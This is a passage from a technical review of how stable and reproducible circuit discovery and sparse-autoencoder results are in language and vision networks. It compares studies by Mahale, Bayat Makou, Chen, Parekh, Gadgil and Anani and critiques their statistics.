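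flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. The circuits produced nine different statements, so the rate could be at most about 89%. The observed rate was 73.2%, and it stayed between 70% and 77% with different boundaries between the size categories.

The most common statement, at 41% of specifications, describes a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, at 28%, describes a sparse circuit in the late layers. The two statements mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the first statement, and they account for 87% of its occurrences. Mahale considers the statements contradictory, and a regulator who received both would have reason to be confused, but both could be accurate, because a small circuit in the late layers could lie inside a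 large one that is mostly in the early layers.

Mahale then calculated the flip rate between specifications that share one setting:

| Setting held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

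No single rule about settings would bring the statements close to agreement. The small effect of the seed means only that fixing the sample of prompts helps little while everything else varies. Reruns with new prompts may still disagree.

Controlling for size reduced the flip rate the most. When Mahale removed the size description from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the rate was 27.1%. This is the fairest of the headline figures, since the statements can then differ only in the layers they name, but it averages over two very different groups. Same-size pairs of circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always led to the same statement, probably because circuits that large include so much of the network. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, which are more useful as explanations, about 45% of same-size pairs led to different statements.

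### Comparison with random circuits

Mahale also replaced each circuit with a random set of the same number of edges and repeated this 1,000 times. The random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, lower than the real ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that circuit discovery is less consistent than picking edges at random. Breaking the result down by size shows why that conclusion is wrong:

| Edges | Number of circuits | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
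|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so it always leads to the same statement. These large random circuits lower the overall flip rate for random selection. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the average flip rate was 27% for the real circuits and 42% for the random ones, reversing the overall order. The real circuits do contain information, but they have an advantage only at 200 edges or fewer.

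The large random circuits also show that agreement can be weak evidence. The statements drawn from them agree perfectly, even though their edges were chosen without regard to the network's behaviour. Statements can agree simply because the description is so coarse that any circuit would lead to it.

Circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Mahale used a measure from Bayat Makou and colleagues to check whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, but circuits can agree by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.015 overall and no higher than 0.05 at any circuit size, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

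### Whether all the settings are defensible

More than half of the specifications, 52%, produced no circuit because none passed the threshold rule. The losses were very uneven:

| Evaluation metric | Specifications without a circuit |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63% |
| Logit difference | 68% |
| Sufficiency | 78% |

Comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing the circuit, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness was meant to account for a quarter of the specifications but accounts for 52% of the circuits. It has even more weight in the 59.4% flip rate with the metric fixed, because about 77% of the pairs that share a metric share this one. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before registering the plan and did not adjust for it afterwards. Making no adjustment prevents the analyst from choosing a convenient correction, but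 it leaves the figures describing an unbalanced set of choices.

Many of the surviving circuits would probably not appear in a paper. Accuracy was about 51% for the smallest circuits and rose to 95% for larger ones. If a circuit counts as right when it prefers the correct name to the other one, 51% is about chance. A third of the circuits have only 10 edges. An analyst who required a circuit to perform the task before describing it would reject most of these, and Mahale does not report the flip rate for the circuits that would remain.

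The discovery objective that crashed is a smaller problem. It failed in all 220 of its runs because of an error in the software library that Miller and colleagues released with their study. Mahale did not fix the error because the aim was to test the tools as they are. The failure leaves fewer settings to compare but does not bias the comparison between those that remain.

A setting can also appear in a published implementation without suiting the question. The grid mixes types of ablation, and the Tracr programs show that different types can have different correct circuits, so some of the flips are legitimate differences between questions. Fixing the ablation alone reduces the flip rate by only 3 percentage points, but the metric, the corrupted prompts and the size of the circuit still vary. A direct test of reliability would hold all of these fixed and change only the choices that should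 not matter. The grid is poorly suited to this test because some groups would contain only two to five specifications, too few for Mahale's confidence intervals to work.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to other networks and tasks. Mahale registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

Mahale proposes that providers should file a statement only if a large share of the defensible specifications lead to it. The loosest standard considered is 80%, and the most common statement reached 41%. The share depends on which settings are listed and how many versions of each are included. If a list contains nine close variants of one method and one version of another, the first method's statement can reach 90% without independent support. Mahale's rule requires analysts to publish the list and cite a source for each setting, which would expose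 such a choice but not prevent it.

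## Whether different circuits perform the same computation

Two circuits that share few edges may still do the same thing, for example if the network can send the same information along different edges. The Jaccard index measures only structural agreement, which is how far two circuits consist of the same parts. Functional agreement, which is how far they behave in the same way, has no standard measure, and the tests for it vary in strictness. A test may check whether two circuits are equally accurate, are right on the same prompts, give every possible answer the same score, or keep working when they exchange internal activations.

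Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a discovery method often picks different members of a set of equivalent circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for circuits that share as few edges as possible and find many that perform the same task. Mahale, however, finds that circuits from different settings agree on individual prompts hardly more than expected by chance.

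### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the network has to predict the target. The words are grouped into four bands by how often they occur in the network's training text, and each band covers about a 3.5-fold range of frequencies. All the words in a prompt come from one band, except in a control condition that mixes the bands in natural proportions. The rule for finding the target is the same in every condition.

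They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three separate samples of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. Most of the difference between circuits for different bands is not evidence of specialisation, because it would have occurred without any change of band. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37, and circuits from different samples of the same band scored 0.39. The gap between these two scores was small (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable in all five models.

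To test whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other bands' prompts. On average, circuits were only 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on their own band. The gap was larger in Pythia-1.4B. On prompts from the two rarer bands, those bands' own circuits scored 80% and 86%, while circuits from the two more common bands averaged 72%. But the rare-word circuits did at least as well on common words as the common-word circuits did. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits have more edges and include most of those in the common-word circuits. This explanation does not require a separate mechanism for rare words, but it does mean that the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

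A further test starts from the edges found in all five conditions, adds the other edges from one band's circuit, and measures the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band

An efficiency of 1 means the added edges raise accuracy equally on all bands, and a value near 0 means they raise it only on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the same band and 0.733 on the others, for an efficiency of 0.97. Pythia-70M, which performs the task poorly, had the lowest efficiency, 0.81. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

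The test seems to have added edges shared by two, three or four conditions as well, although the paper describes the added edges as specific to one condition. In every model, the gain equals the whole difference between the shared edges and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test still shows that whole circuits transfer well, but it is weaker evidence about edges unique to one condition.

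The edges common to all five conditions are not enough to match the full circuit's accuracy, and in Pythia-1.4B they recover only 14% of it. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore share most of the edges of a working circuit, but each omits a few that most of the others include. The shared part contains the known copying mechanism, in which some attention heads record which word came before each position and others, called induction heads, use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend to the answer in this way are in the part shared by all five conditions.

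Circuits from different samples of one band show the same pattern. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three samples' circuits. Yet across the five models, circuits kept 99 to 102% of their accuracy on prompts from another sample of the same band. The edges that vary between circuits are mostly marginal. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges with EAP-IG, edges found in only one condition typically ranked at or below the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while shared edges ranked well above it.

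A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also gave 75 circuits, with a transfer efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99 between matched bands. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the better direction of transfer reversed in four of the five models. This fits the view that the imbalance on the copying task comes from circuit size.

### What the transfer tests could detect

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer broke copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks did the reverse.

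In these six networks, the same analysis found that circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. The tests can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, at least when these use different kinds of component. Mechanisms in a pretrained network might be less clearly separated.

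For the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They attribute it to resample ablation because it disappeared when they replaced the excluded activations with zeros. However, zero ablation left the three largest models close to zero accuracy, so there was hardly any effect to compare. With mean ablation the advantage was not statistically significant, but its estimated size in those three models was 5 to 7 points, larger than with resample ablation. Weak specialisation is still possible. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for all positions in the prompt, so the tests could miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

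**Interchange interventions** test the whole network rather than the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the activation at the final position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt from a different band. In models above 70 million parameters, the network then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands were within 0.4 points of those for swaps within a band. Swaps in the first three layers never worked, and the best results in Pythia-1.4B came at layer 21 of 24, where the activation may already contain the answer. The result shows that the network stores the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but it is weaker evidence that the network finds the answer in the same way.

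How researchers test a circuit also affects whether they notice differences. Many studies test circuits at the source level, keeping all of a component's outgoing edges if any one of them is in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 12% with only the edges common to all conditions and about 97% with all outgoing edges from their sources. In Pythia-70M, the same change raised accuracy by 22 points. A source-level test can thus give a nearly perfect score to a set of edges that cannot do the task, because most of the connections producing that score are outside the set. The test also cannot distinguish two circuits that have the same sources but different edges.

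### Searching for disagreement

Reruns reveal alternative circuits only if the method happens to reach them, so Chen and colleagues instead reward the method for finding something different. They use DiscoGP, which learns a circuit by gradient descent. Each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ, and σ(lₑ), a value between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly the method favours keeping the edge. The loss has four parts:

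loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λₒ · overlap

Fidelity penalises a circuit that performs the task badly, sparsity penalises the number of edges, and completeness penalises a circuit if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. The new term is the overlap with the edges R of a circuit found earlier:

overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ) over all edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the network. All edges outside the circuit carry zeros. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that works under this condition a "sheaf", to distinguish it from one that needs those edges to carry activations from corrupted prompts.

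On IOI in GPT-2 small, this search produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges and score 0.019. Two circuits found by changing only the seed, without the overlap penalty, scored 0.185. On eight other benchmarks, covering grammar and Python documentation, the index was 0.05 to 0.11 with the penalty and 0.20 to 0.26 without it. A researcher who relied on reruns would therefore have overestimated how much the task constrains the circuit.

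The index of 0.041 may be a favourable case, because in a later series of 20 searches on IOI, the first two circuits found with the penalty shared 213 of 1,654 edges, an index of 0.13. The two circuits with the 0.041 index have 64% of their components in common, but each uses about 70% of all components, so we would expect 54% by chance.

Two good circuits with little overlap are enough to refute the claim that a task has only one circuit, but no number of matching reruns can prove it. A failed search for such a pair is also informative, because an edge that the method keeps despite a penalty for using it is probably hard to replace. But the penalty changes what disagreement between circuits means, much as training autoencoders to agree changes what their agreement means. The disagreement no longer measures how unstable the method is in ordinary use, and the search may reach unusual circuits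 that no one would otherwise have found.

### What twenty circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each task. For IOI, the results were:

| | New seeds only | With overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges found in any circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges found in all 20 | 20 | 11 |

They interpret the tiny intersection as evidence against a common core. However, an intersection cannot grow as circuits are added, and 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Chen and colleagues also report that the 11 shared edges reach over 90% accuracy when run alone. The circuits therefore differ in about 99% of their edges but share a small part that can do most of the task. The Jaccard index does not reflect this because it weights every edge equally.

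An exhaustive search within those 11 edges found a three-edge circuit that scores 86.7%. The edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and then to the output. The chain feeds only the head's value input, which determines what information the head passes on but not which positions it attends to.

A likely explanation is that this circuit counts names. In the hand-built IOI circuit, head 10.7 is classed as one that lowers the score of any name it attends to. With no information about where to look, the head presumably attends to all words about equally. It would then lower the score of the repeated name roughly twice as much as that of the other name, so the correct name would score higher. In the hand-built circuit, by contrast, some heads detect the repeated name, and others use this information to attend to the remaining one.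 If this explanation is right, the three-edge circuit gets most answers right with an algorithm that is not the network's main one.

Chen and colleagues also use the three edges to argue that no component is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a chain, and removing one already breaks it. They must therefore also matter through other paths.

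When Chen and colleagues searched again with all three edges prohibited, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full IOI task. They did find good circuits when they separated the prompts by the order of the names. But the answer is always the first name mentioned in one of these groups and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either group by using position alone, without identifying the repeated name. Success on the separate groups therefore does not show that a circuit can do the full task without the three edges.

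### Whether the intact network uses these circuits

A circuit that can do a task alone need not be one that the network uses. Chen and colleagues say their alternative circuits are already active during normal operation, but they test each circuit with every other edge set to zero, which never happens in normal operation. Choosing the edges also involves training 32,491 on-off switches on the task, which might assemble a working route from parts that the network normally uses for something else. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would show how much the switches can achieve without any learned mechanism.

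The accuracy of the rest of the network also gives reason to doubt that the two circuits are independent mechanisms. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit, A, from GPT-2 leaves an accuracy of 46%, about the level of guessing. The remaining network still contains 1,193 of the 1,289 edges of circuit B, which scores 100% when run alone, so an independent B should have kept the network working. B may depend on the 96 edges it shares with A, which would mean the two are not independent. Or the rest of the network may interfere with B, which would mean B does not determine the answer when it runs inside the network. The completeness term favours circuits whose removal makes the network fail, so it makes low accuracy after removal more likely.

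**Backup components** are a more familiar reason why a task might have several circuits. In GPT-2, some attention heads contribute little to IOI until a researcher ablates the heads that normally copy the name, and then partly replace them. The same behaviour in other networks is known as the hydra effect. Backup can make discovery unstable even when the intact network mainly uses one circuit, because ACDC may keep either the main head or its backup, depending on which it tests first. The direction of patching also affects which heads are found. If either head can supply the answer, corrupting one in a clean run has little effect, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so only restoring reveals both.

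Chen and colleagues argue that backup cannot explain their results because it occurs only after an ablation. But when they test circuit B, they set circuit A's edges to zero, except the few that the two circuits share. This is when backup heads would take over. B could therefore be a backup route, a second route that is always active, or a combination that the search created. Bayat Makou and colleagues more cautiously regard their results as direct evidence that discovery is unstable and that different small circuits can be equivalent, but not as proof that the network itself runs several independent pathways.

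### The theoretical argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output scores and that these contributions add up. A network has so many possible sets of edges that some sets with little overlap should have nearly equal sums. If the network scores the right answer above the others by a margin γ, and each of a circuit's scores differs from the network's by less than γ/2, the circuit gives the same answer.

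Their main theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Two of its conditions are that two sets of edges with little overlap have matching contributions, and that a circuit's scores differ from the full network's by less than half the margin. Any circuit that satisfies the second condition already gives the right answers.

The appendix tries to derive the matching pair by counting. It divides the possible output scores into K small bins. If there are more circuits of s edges than bins, two circuits must fall into the same one. They can be chosen to have little overlap if

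C(E, s) / K > 1 + V

where E is the number of edges and V is the number of circuits that overlap heavily with a given one. The difficulty is that K grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof uses a coarse graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 edges, so there are fewer than 10⁴⁶ circuits of any one size. If each prompt had a single output score and that score had only ten bins, 46 prompts would already give as many bins as circuits. The guarantee therefore fails for any realistic set of prompts, although matching circuits may still exist.

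Even when the condition holds, it shows only that two circuits resemble each other. Two circuits that both fail at the task could also fall in the same bin. The assumption that contributions are additive is also doubtful, because removing 97% of a network's edges changes the inputs to the remaining components.

### Reruns of other methods

Chen and colleagues also looked for multiple circuits with three other methods, without an overlap penalty. For ACDC, they changed only the order in which it tests attention heads within a layer, which is arbitrary. When they ablated edges using activations from corrupted prompts, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges, about half of a typical circuit, appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 appeared in every run. Accuracy averaged 91% with corrupted-prompt activations and 88% with zero ablation,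 so these circuits are less convincing alternatives than the nearly perfect ones from DiscoGP.

In the EAP experiment, only the names in the prompts changed. Overlap between the circuits fell as they grew, but the circuits performed IOI poorly. This is evidence that EAP is sensitive to the sample of prompts, not that a task has several good circuits.

Edge Pruning also learns which edges to keep. When its loss measured only the answer to the task, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an index of 0.06. When the loss measured how well the circuit reproduced the network's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest index was 0.34. On Python documentation, the same change raised the lowest index from 0.11 to 0.34. Many different circuits can produce the correct one of two names, but fewer can reproduce all of the network's predictions. Some of the variety that Chen and colleagues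 found may therefore be due to their lenient accuracy test.

### Agreement at the level of chance

Mahale raises the possibility of equivalent circuits as the strongest objection to the finding that settings change the explanation. The answer is the kappa of 0.015, since interchangeable circuits should be right and wrong on the same prompts. The three studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Mahale |
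|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Copying a word | IOI | IOI |
| Networks | Five Pythia models | Mainly GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small |
| Method | Mainly ACDC | Mainly DiscoGP | EAP and its variants |
| What changes | Word frequency and prompt sample | Seed and overlap penalty | Seven analysis settings |
| Circuit accuracy | 88–96% on average, above 70M parameters | Nearly 100% | 51–95%, depending on size |
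| Main functional test | Accuracy on other bands | Accuracy when run alone | Same prompts right and wrong |

The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agree on 78 to 93% of prompts in models above 70 million parameters, compared with 60% in Mahale's study. Most of this higher agreement can be explained by the circuits' accuracy. Two circuits that are each right on 88% of prompts, the average for Pythia-1.4B, would agree on 79% if their errors were unrelated. At 96%, the average for Pythia-410M, they would agree on 93%. These values nearly match the ends of the reported range. Agreement also rises with accuracy in Mahale's data, from 52% to 92% as accuracy rises from 51% to 95%.

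Using kappa, which corrects for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues also found low agreement, with values of 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and close to zero for circuits from the same band. It would be strange for circuits from the same band to have less in common, but the calculation may explain the result. Those circuits come from different samples, each with its own test prompts. If the calculation paired results from unrelated prompts, kappa would be near zero no matter what the circuits compute. Mahale's figure may have the same problem, because the seed selects the prompts and about four fifths of all pairs have different seeds. Mahale does not explain how the calculation matched prompts across seeds.

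Even a correctly calculated kappa measures only whether errors coincide. Two circuits with the same mechanism would have a kappa of zero if unrelated noise from their other edges made each fail on a random 5% of prompts. Conversely, two different mechanisms could have a high kappa if both fail on unusual names. Transfer tests can't show whether two circuits use the same algorithm either, because any two circuits that solve the task will pass.

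Mahale's smallest circuits are right only about half the time, too rarely to count as performing IOI, so their disagreement is not evidence against a set of equivalent circuits that do perform it. The larger circuits are a better test. Their kappa is still below 0.05, but they make few errors to compare. Mahale's evidence shows that defensible settings do not reliably lead to interchangeable circuits, but not that accurate circuits use different mechanisms.

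A direct test would apply all three approaches to one network and one task. Researchers would collect circuits from reruns, from changed settings and from searches with an overlap penalty, and keep only those of similar size that meet the same accuracy standard. They would then run every circuit with the same ablation on the same new prompts, including some that the full network gets wrong. They would learn more from comparing the scores given to each answer than from counting right and wrong answers. Networks with two known rules, like those in the positive control, would show how much the scores differ when the mechanisms really differ.

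The last step would be to take the intact network and corrupt the edges found only in circuit A, those found only in B, and those in both. Random sets of edges of the same size would be corrupted for comparison. If A and B are independent routes, corrupting either one alone should do little damage and corrupting both should do a lot. If they are versions of one mechanism, most of the damage should come from the edges they share. If corrupting the edges found only in B does no more damage than corrupting random ones, whether or not A is intact, then B can do the task but the network does not rely on it.

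## Methods built to give stable results

Fixing the seed makes a sparse autoencoder perfectly stable but no more accurate. If one laboratory always trains with seed 1 and another always with seed 2, each reproduces its own dictionary every time, but the two dictionaries might share only 42% of their features by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

Researchers have found less trivial ways to make results stable. Some combine many runs or settings and keep what recurs, one group adds a mathematical guarantee, and others restrict the solutions that training can reach. To show that a more stable result is also closer to the truth, researchers need a separate test, such as faithfulness on held-out prompts, transfer to new data or recovery of known features.

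### Voting across settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, starts from an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the network's MLP blocks, and its edges carry the direct effect of one feature on another. An analyst prunes this graph with two thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges, and different thresholds leave different circuits. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under B settings and gives each edge a stability score:

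s(e) = number of settings that keep edge e / B

Core edges survive every setting, contingent edges survive at least half, and noise edges survive fewer than half. The core is the consensus circuit.

This vote adds nothing if each setting is looser than the one before, because the core is then whatever the tightest setting keeps. When Parekh used three such settings on Gemma-2-2B, the core matched the circuit from a single setting on all 50 prompts. Parekh therefore crosses the thresholds, pairing a strict one for nodes with a lenient one for edges and vice versa. With nine crossed settings, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.33, and the core matched the circuit from a single setting on only 8 prompts.

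The idea comes from **stability selection**, a statistical method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann published in 2010. A statistician who wants to know which of p variables matter draws many random halves of the data, runs the same selection procedure on each half, and keeps the variables that it selects in more than a share π of them. If the procedure selects q variables on average, the expected number of irrelevant variables kept is at most

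q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

With 32,491 candidates, 200 selected on average and π = 0.9, the bound is about 1.5. It assumes that the procedure does no worse than guessing and is equally likely to select any irrelevant variable. Parekh acknowledges that CIRCUS has no such guarantee, because its settings are a fixed list, not random samples.

CIRCUS also keeps the data and the edge scores fixed, so the vote cannot correct a wrong score. An edge with a large score will survive most thresholds even if that score is wrong. In a grid of 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the mean influence of edges that survived only one. The stability score therefore partly reflects the original score. CEAP is meant to improve the scores themselves.

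To test the core independently, Parekh took the activations of its nodes from a prompt with a different answer, inserted them into the original run, and measured how far the output moved towards the other answer. Over 20 prompts, the mean shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for other nodes of similar influence. Inserting the activations of every node found under any setting gave a mean shift of 34.2. The core matters to the output, but the test did not include circuits from single settings, so it does not show that voting beats choosing one threshold. The best single setting for each prompt retained a larger share of total influence than the core on 44 of 50 prompts for Gemma and 14 of 20 for Llama-3.2-1B, though an analyst would not know in advance which setting that was.

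### Pooling and ensembling dictionaries

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* applies a similar vote to dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the features of several TopK autoencoders that differ only in seed, discarding any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They initialize a new autoencoder's dictionary with the 16,384 features that reappear in the most runs, then train the autoencoder briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

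The new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and a modest number of source runs was enough to make most of its features stable. Starting from the features that reappear least gave worse reconstruction than starting from random weights. During the brief training, however, some of the chosen features changed into features that reappear less often, so the most repeatable dictionary was not quite the best for reconstruction.

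Other tests gave mixed results. The pooled autoencoder scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on detecting labelled concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and on the quality of automatic explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly lower on two tests of switching features off. None of these tests checked the features against a known dictionary. A mistaken feature shared by all the source runs would be among the first to enter the pool.

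Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the features instead of choosing among them. In their version of **bagging**, eight autoencoders with different starting weights each reconstruct the activation, and the ensemble averages the results. This is equivalent to joining the eight dictionaries into one and dividing every feature strength by eight. In **boosting**, each new autoencoder learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, and the ensemble adds the results together. The comparison is with a single autoencoder that has as many features as the whole ensemble. Each cell gives stability, then explained variance:

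| Network | Single large autoencoder | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (one layer) | 0.372; 94.6% | 0.745; 89.5% | 0.707; 96.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.204; 98.7% | 0.731; 92.9% | 0.680; 99.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.268; 94.8% | 0.633; 97.4% | 0.583; 99.5% |

Bagging combines autoencoders without changing their features, yet the ensemble scores higher on stability than a single member because of how stability is measured. Gadgil and colleagues score a feature by its highest cosine similarity with any feature in any of four other runs. This means searching 4 dictionaries for single autoencoders, but 32 for ensembles of eight. A feature that reappears in 10% of dictionaries has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of 4, and a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 32.

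The large autoencoder has as many features as the ensembles, so the number of features does not explain its low scores. But its score of 0.204 on Pythia-160M is barely above the roughly 0.15 to 0.18 that random vectors would get. The autoencoder may have trained badly, which would make it a weak baseline.

Bagging, the most stable method, did worst on one downstream test. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which, for example, all the professors were men and all the nurses women. They then switched off the 20 features most closely related to gender and trained the classifier again. On a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means as good as training on balanced data, the large autoencoder scored 0.047 for this pair of professions, boosting 0.066 and bagging 0.021. Bagging came last on all four pairs tested. They suggest that a bagged dictionary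 has more than 20 similar features for gender, so the classifier can still use the rest.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, resample the data, which brings them closer to stability selection than CIRCUS is. Their procedure works with any discovery method that turns a set of examples into a list of components. In an image network, the examples might be 50 photographs of crocodiles and the components the network's channels, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in an image. The procedure has four steps:

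1. Delete each example at random with probability p and run the discovery method on those that remain. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Estimate each component's inclusion probability, which is the share of runs that select it.
3. Certify a component as in the circuit if this probability is reliably above a threshold τ, and as out if the probability of exclusion is.
4. Abstain on every other component and leave it out of the circuit.

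"Reliably" means that the chance of the statistical test making any wrong decision across all components is at most 0.1%. With τ = 0.95 and the 3,840 channels of ResNet-101, a component must appear in about 98% of the runs.

The guarantee covers edits to the set of examples, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Suppose someone makes r edits. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove every example affected, and the discovery method sees the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore lower an inclusion probability by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ still has a majority of the runs as long as

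τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

Solving for r and rounding down gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so the radius is 1. A component at 0.95 could fall no lower than 0.55 after one edit.

This argument certifies a majority vote, not the circuit. At 0.55 the component would still have a majority, but a new run of the procedure would abstain on it and drop it from the circuit. A component just below the threshold could also move above it and enter the circuit. The proof therefore does not support the claim that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged". The certificate also does not show that a component does anything in the network, because a discovery method that ignored the data and always returned the same circuit would have every component certified.

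The larger radii for GPT-2 small need very high deletion rates. For Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues reach a radius of 50 by deleting each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99. Samples then contain one prompt on average, and about 37% are empty. An edge could therefore pass a threshold of 0.9 only if it were in the circuit that the method returns for an empty sample. Redrawing empty samples would avoid this, but the proof does not cover that procedure.

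Anani and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with 40 seeds on 100 ImageNet classes. The mean overlap between circuits was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. But the seed changes only the random deletions, not the photographs or the network. Averaging over 1,000 deletions makes the inclusion probabilities nearly constant, so only components close to the cut-off can change. The underlying discovery method has no random step, so running it once on all 50 photographs would score exactly 1 on this test. Rediscovering the circuits on different kinds of images is a harder test, and there the certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap than uncertified ones.

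The accuracy results look impressive. For ResNet-101, with each kind of circuit at its best-scoring size, they were:

| Test images | Full network | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
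| ImageNet-O (objects outside the network's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits were also about half the size of the uncertified ones. The ImageNet test uses the same photographs as circuit discovery, so only the other four sets test transfer.

The measure has a serious weakness because it tests each circuit only on images assigned to its own class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. This could explain how a circuit scores 94% on images where the full network scores 7%. The ImageNet-O result also suggests this, since those images show objects from outside the network's classes, so no label it can give is correct. Testing the crocodile circuit on other animals would show how much of the gain comes from recognising crocodiles.

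The language tests avoid this problem because the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt. On held-out IOI prompts, the certified and uncertified circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuit needed 13% of the network's edges, while the uncertified one needed 30%. On a harder version with distracting clauses, certification raised accuracy from 85% to 91%. These results are better evidence that abstaining removes unnecessary edges. On a vision transformer, however, certified and uncertified circuits differed in peak accuracy by at most about 2 points.

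### Tying features to the data

Mutual feature regularization makes dictionaries more similar by penalising disagreement. A constraint can achieve this without comparing runs, by reducing the number of places where training can end. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each feature to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be too expensive, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. The dictionary is

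D = WC + Λ

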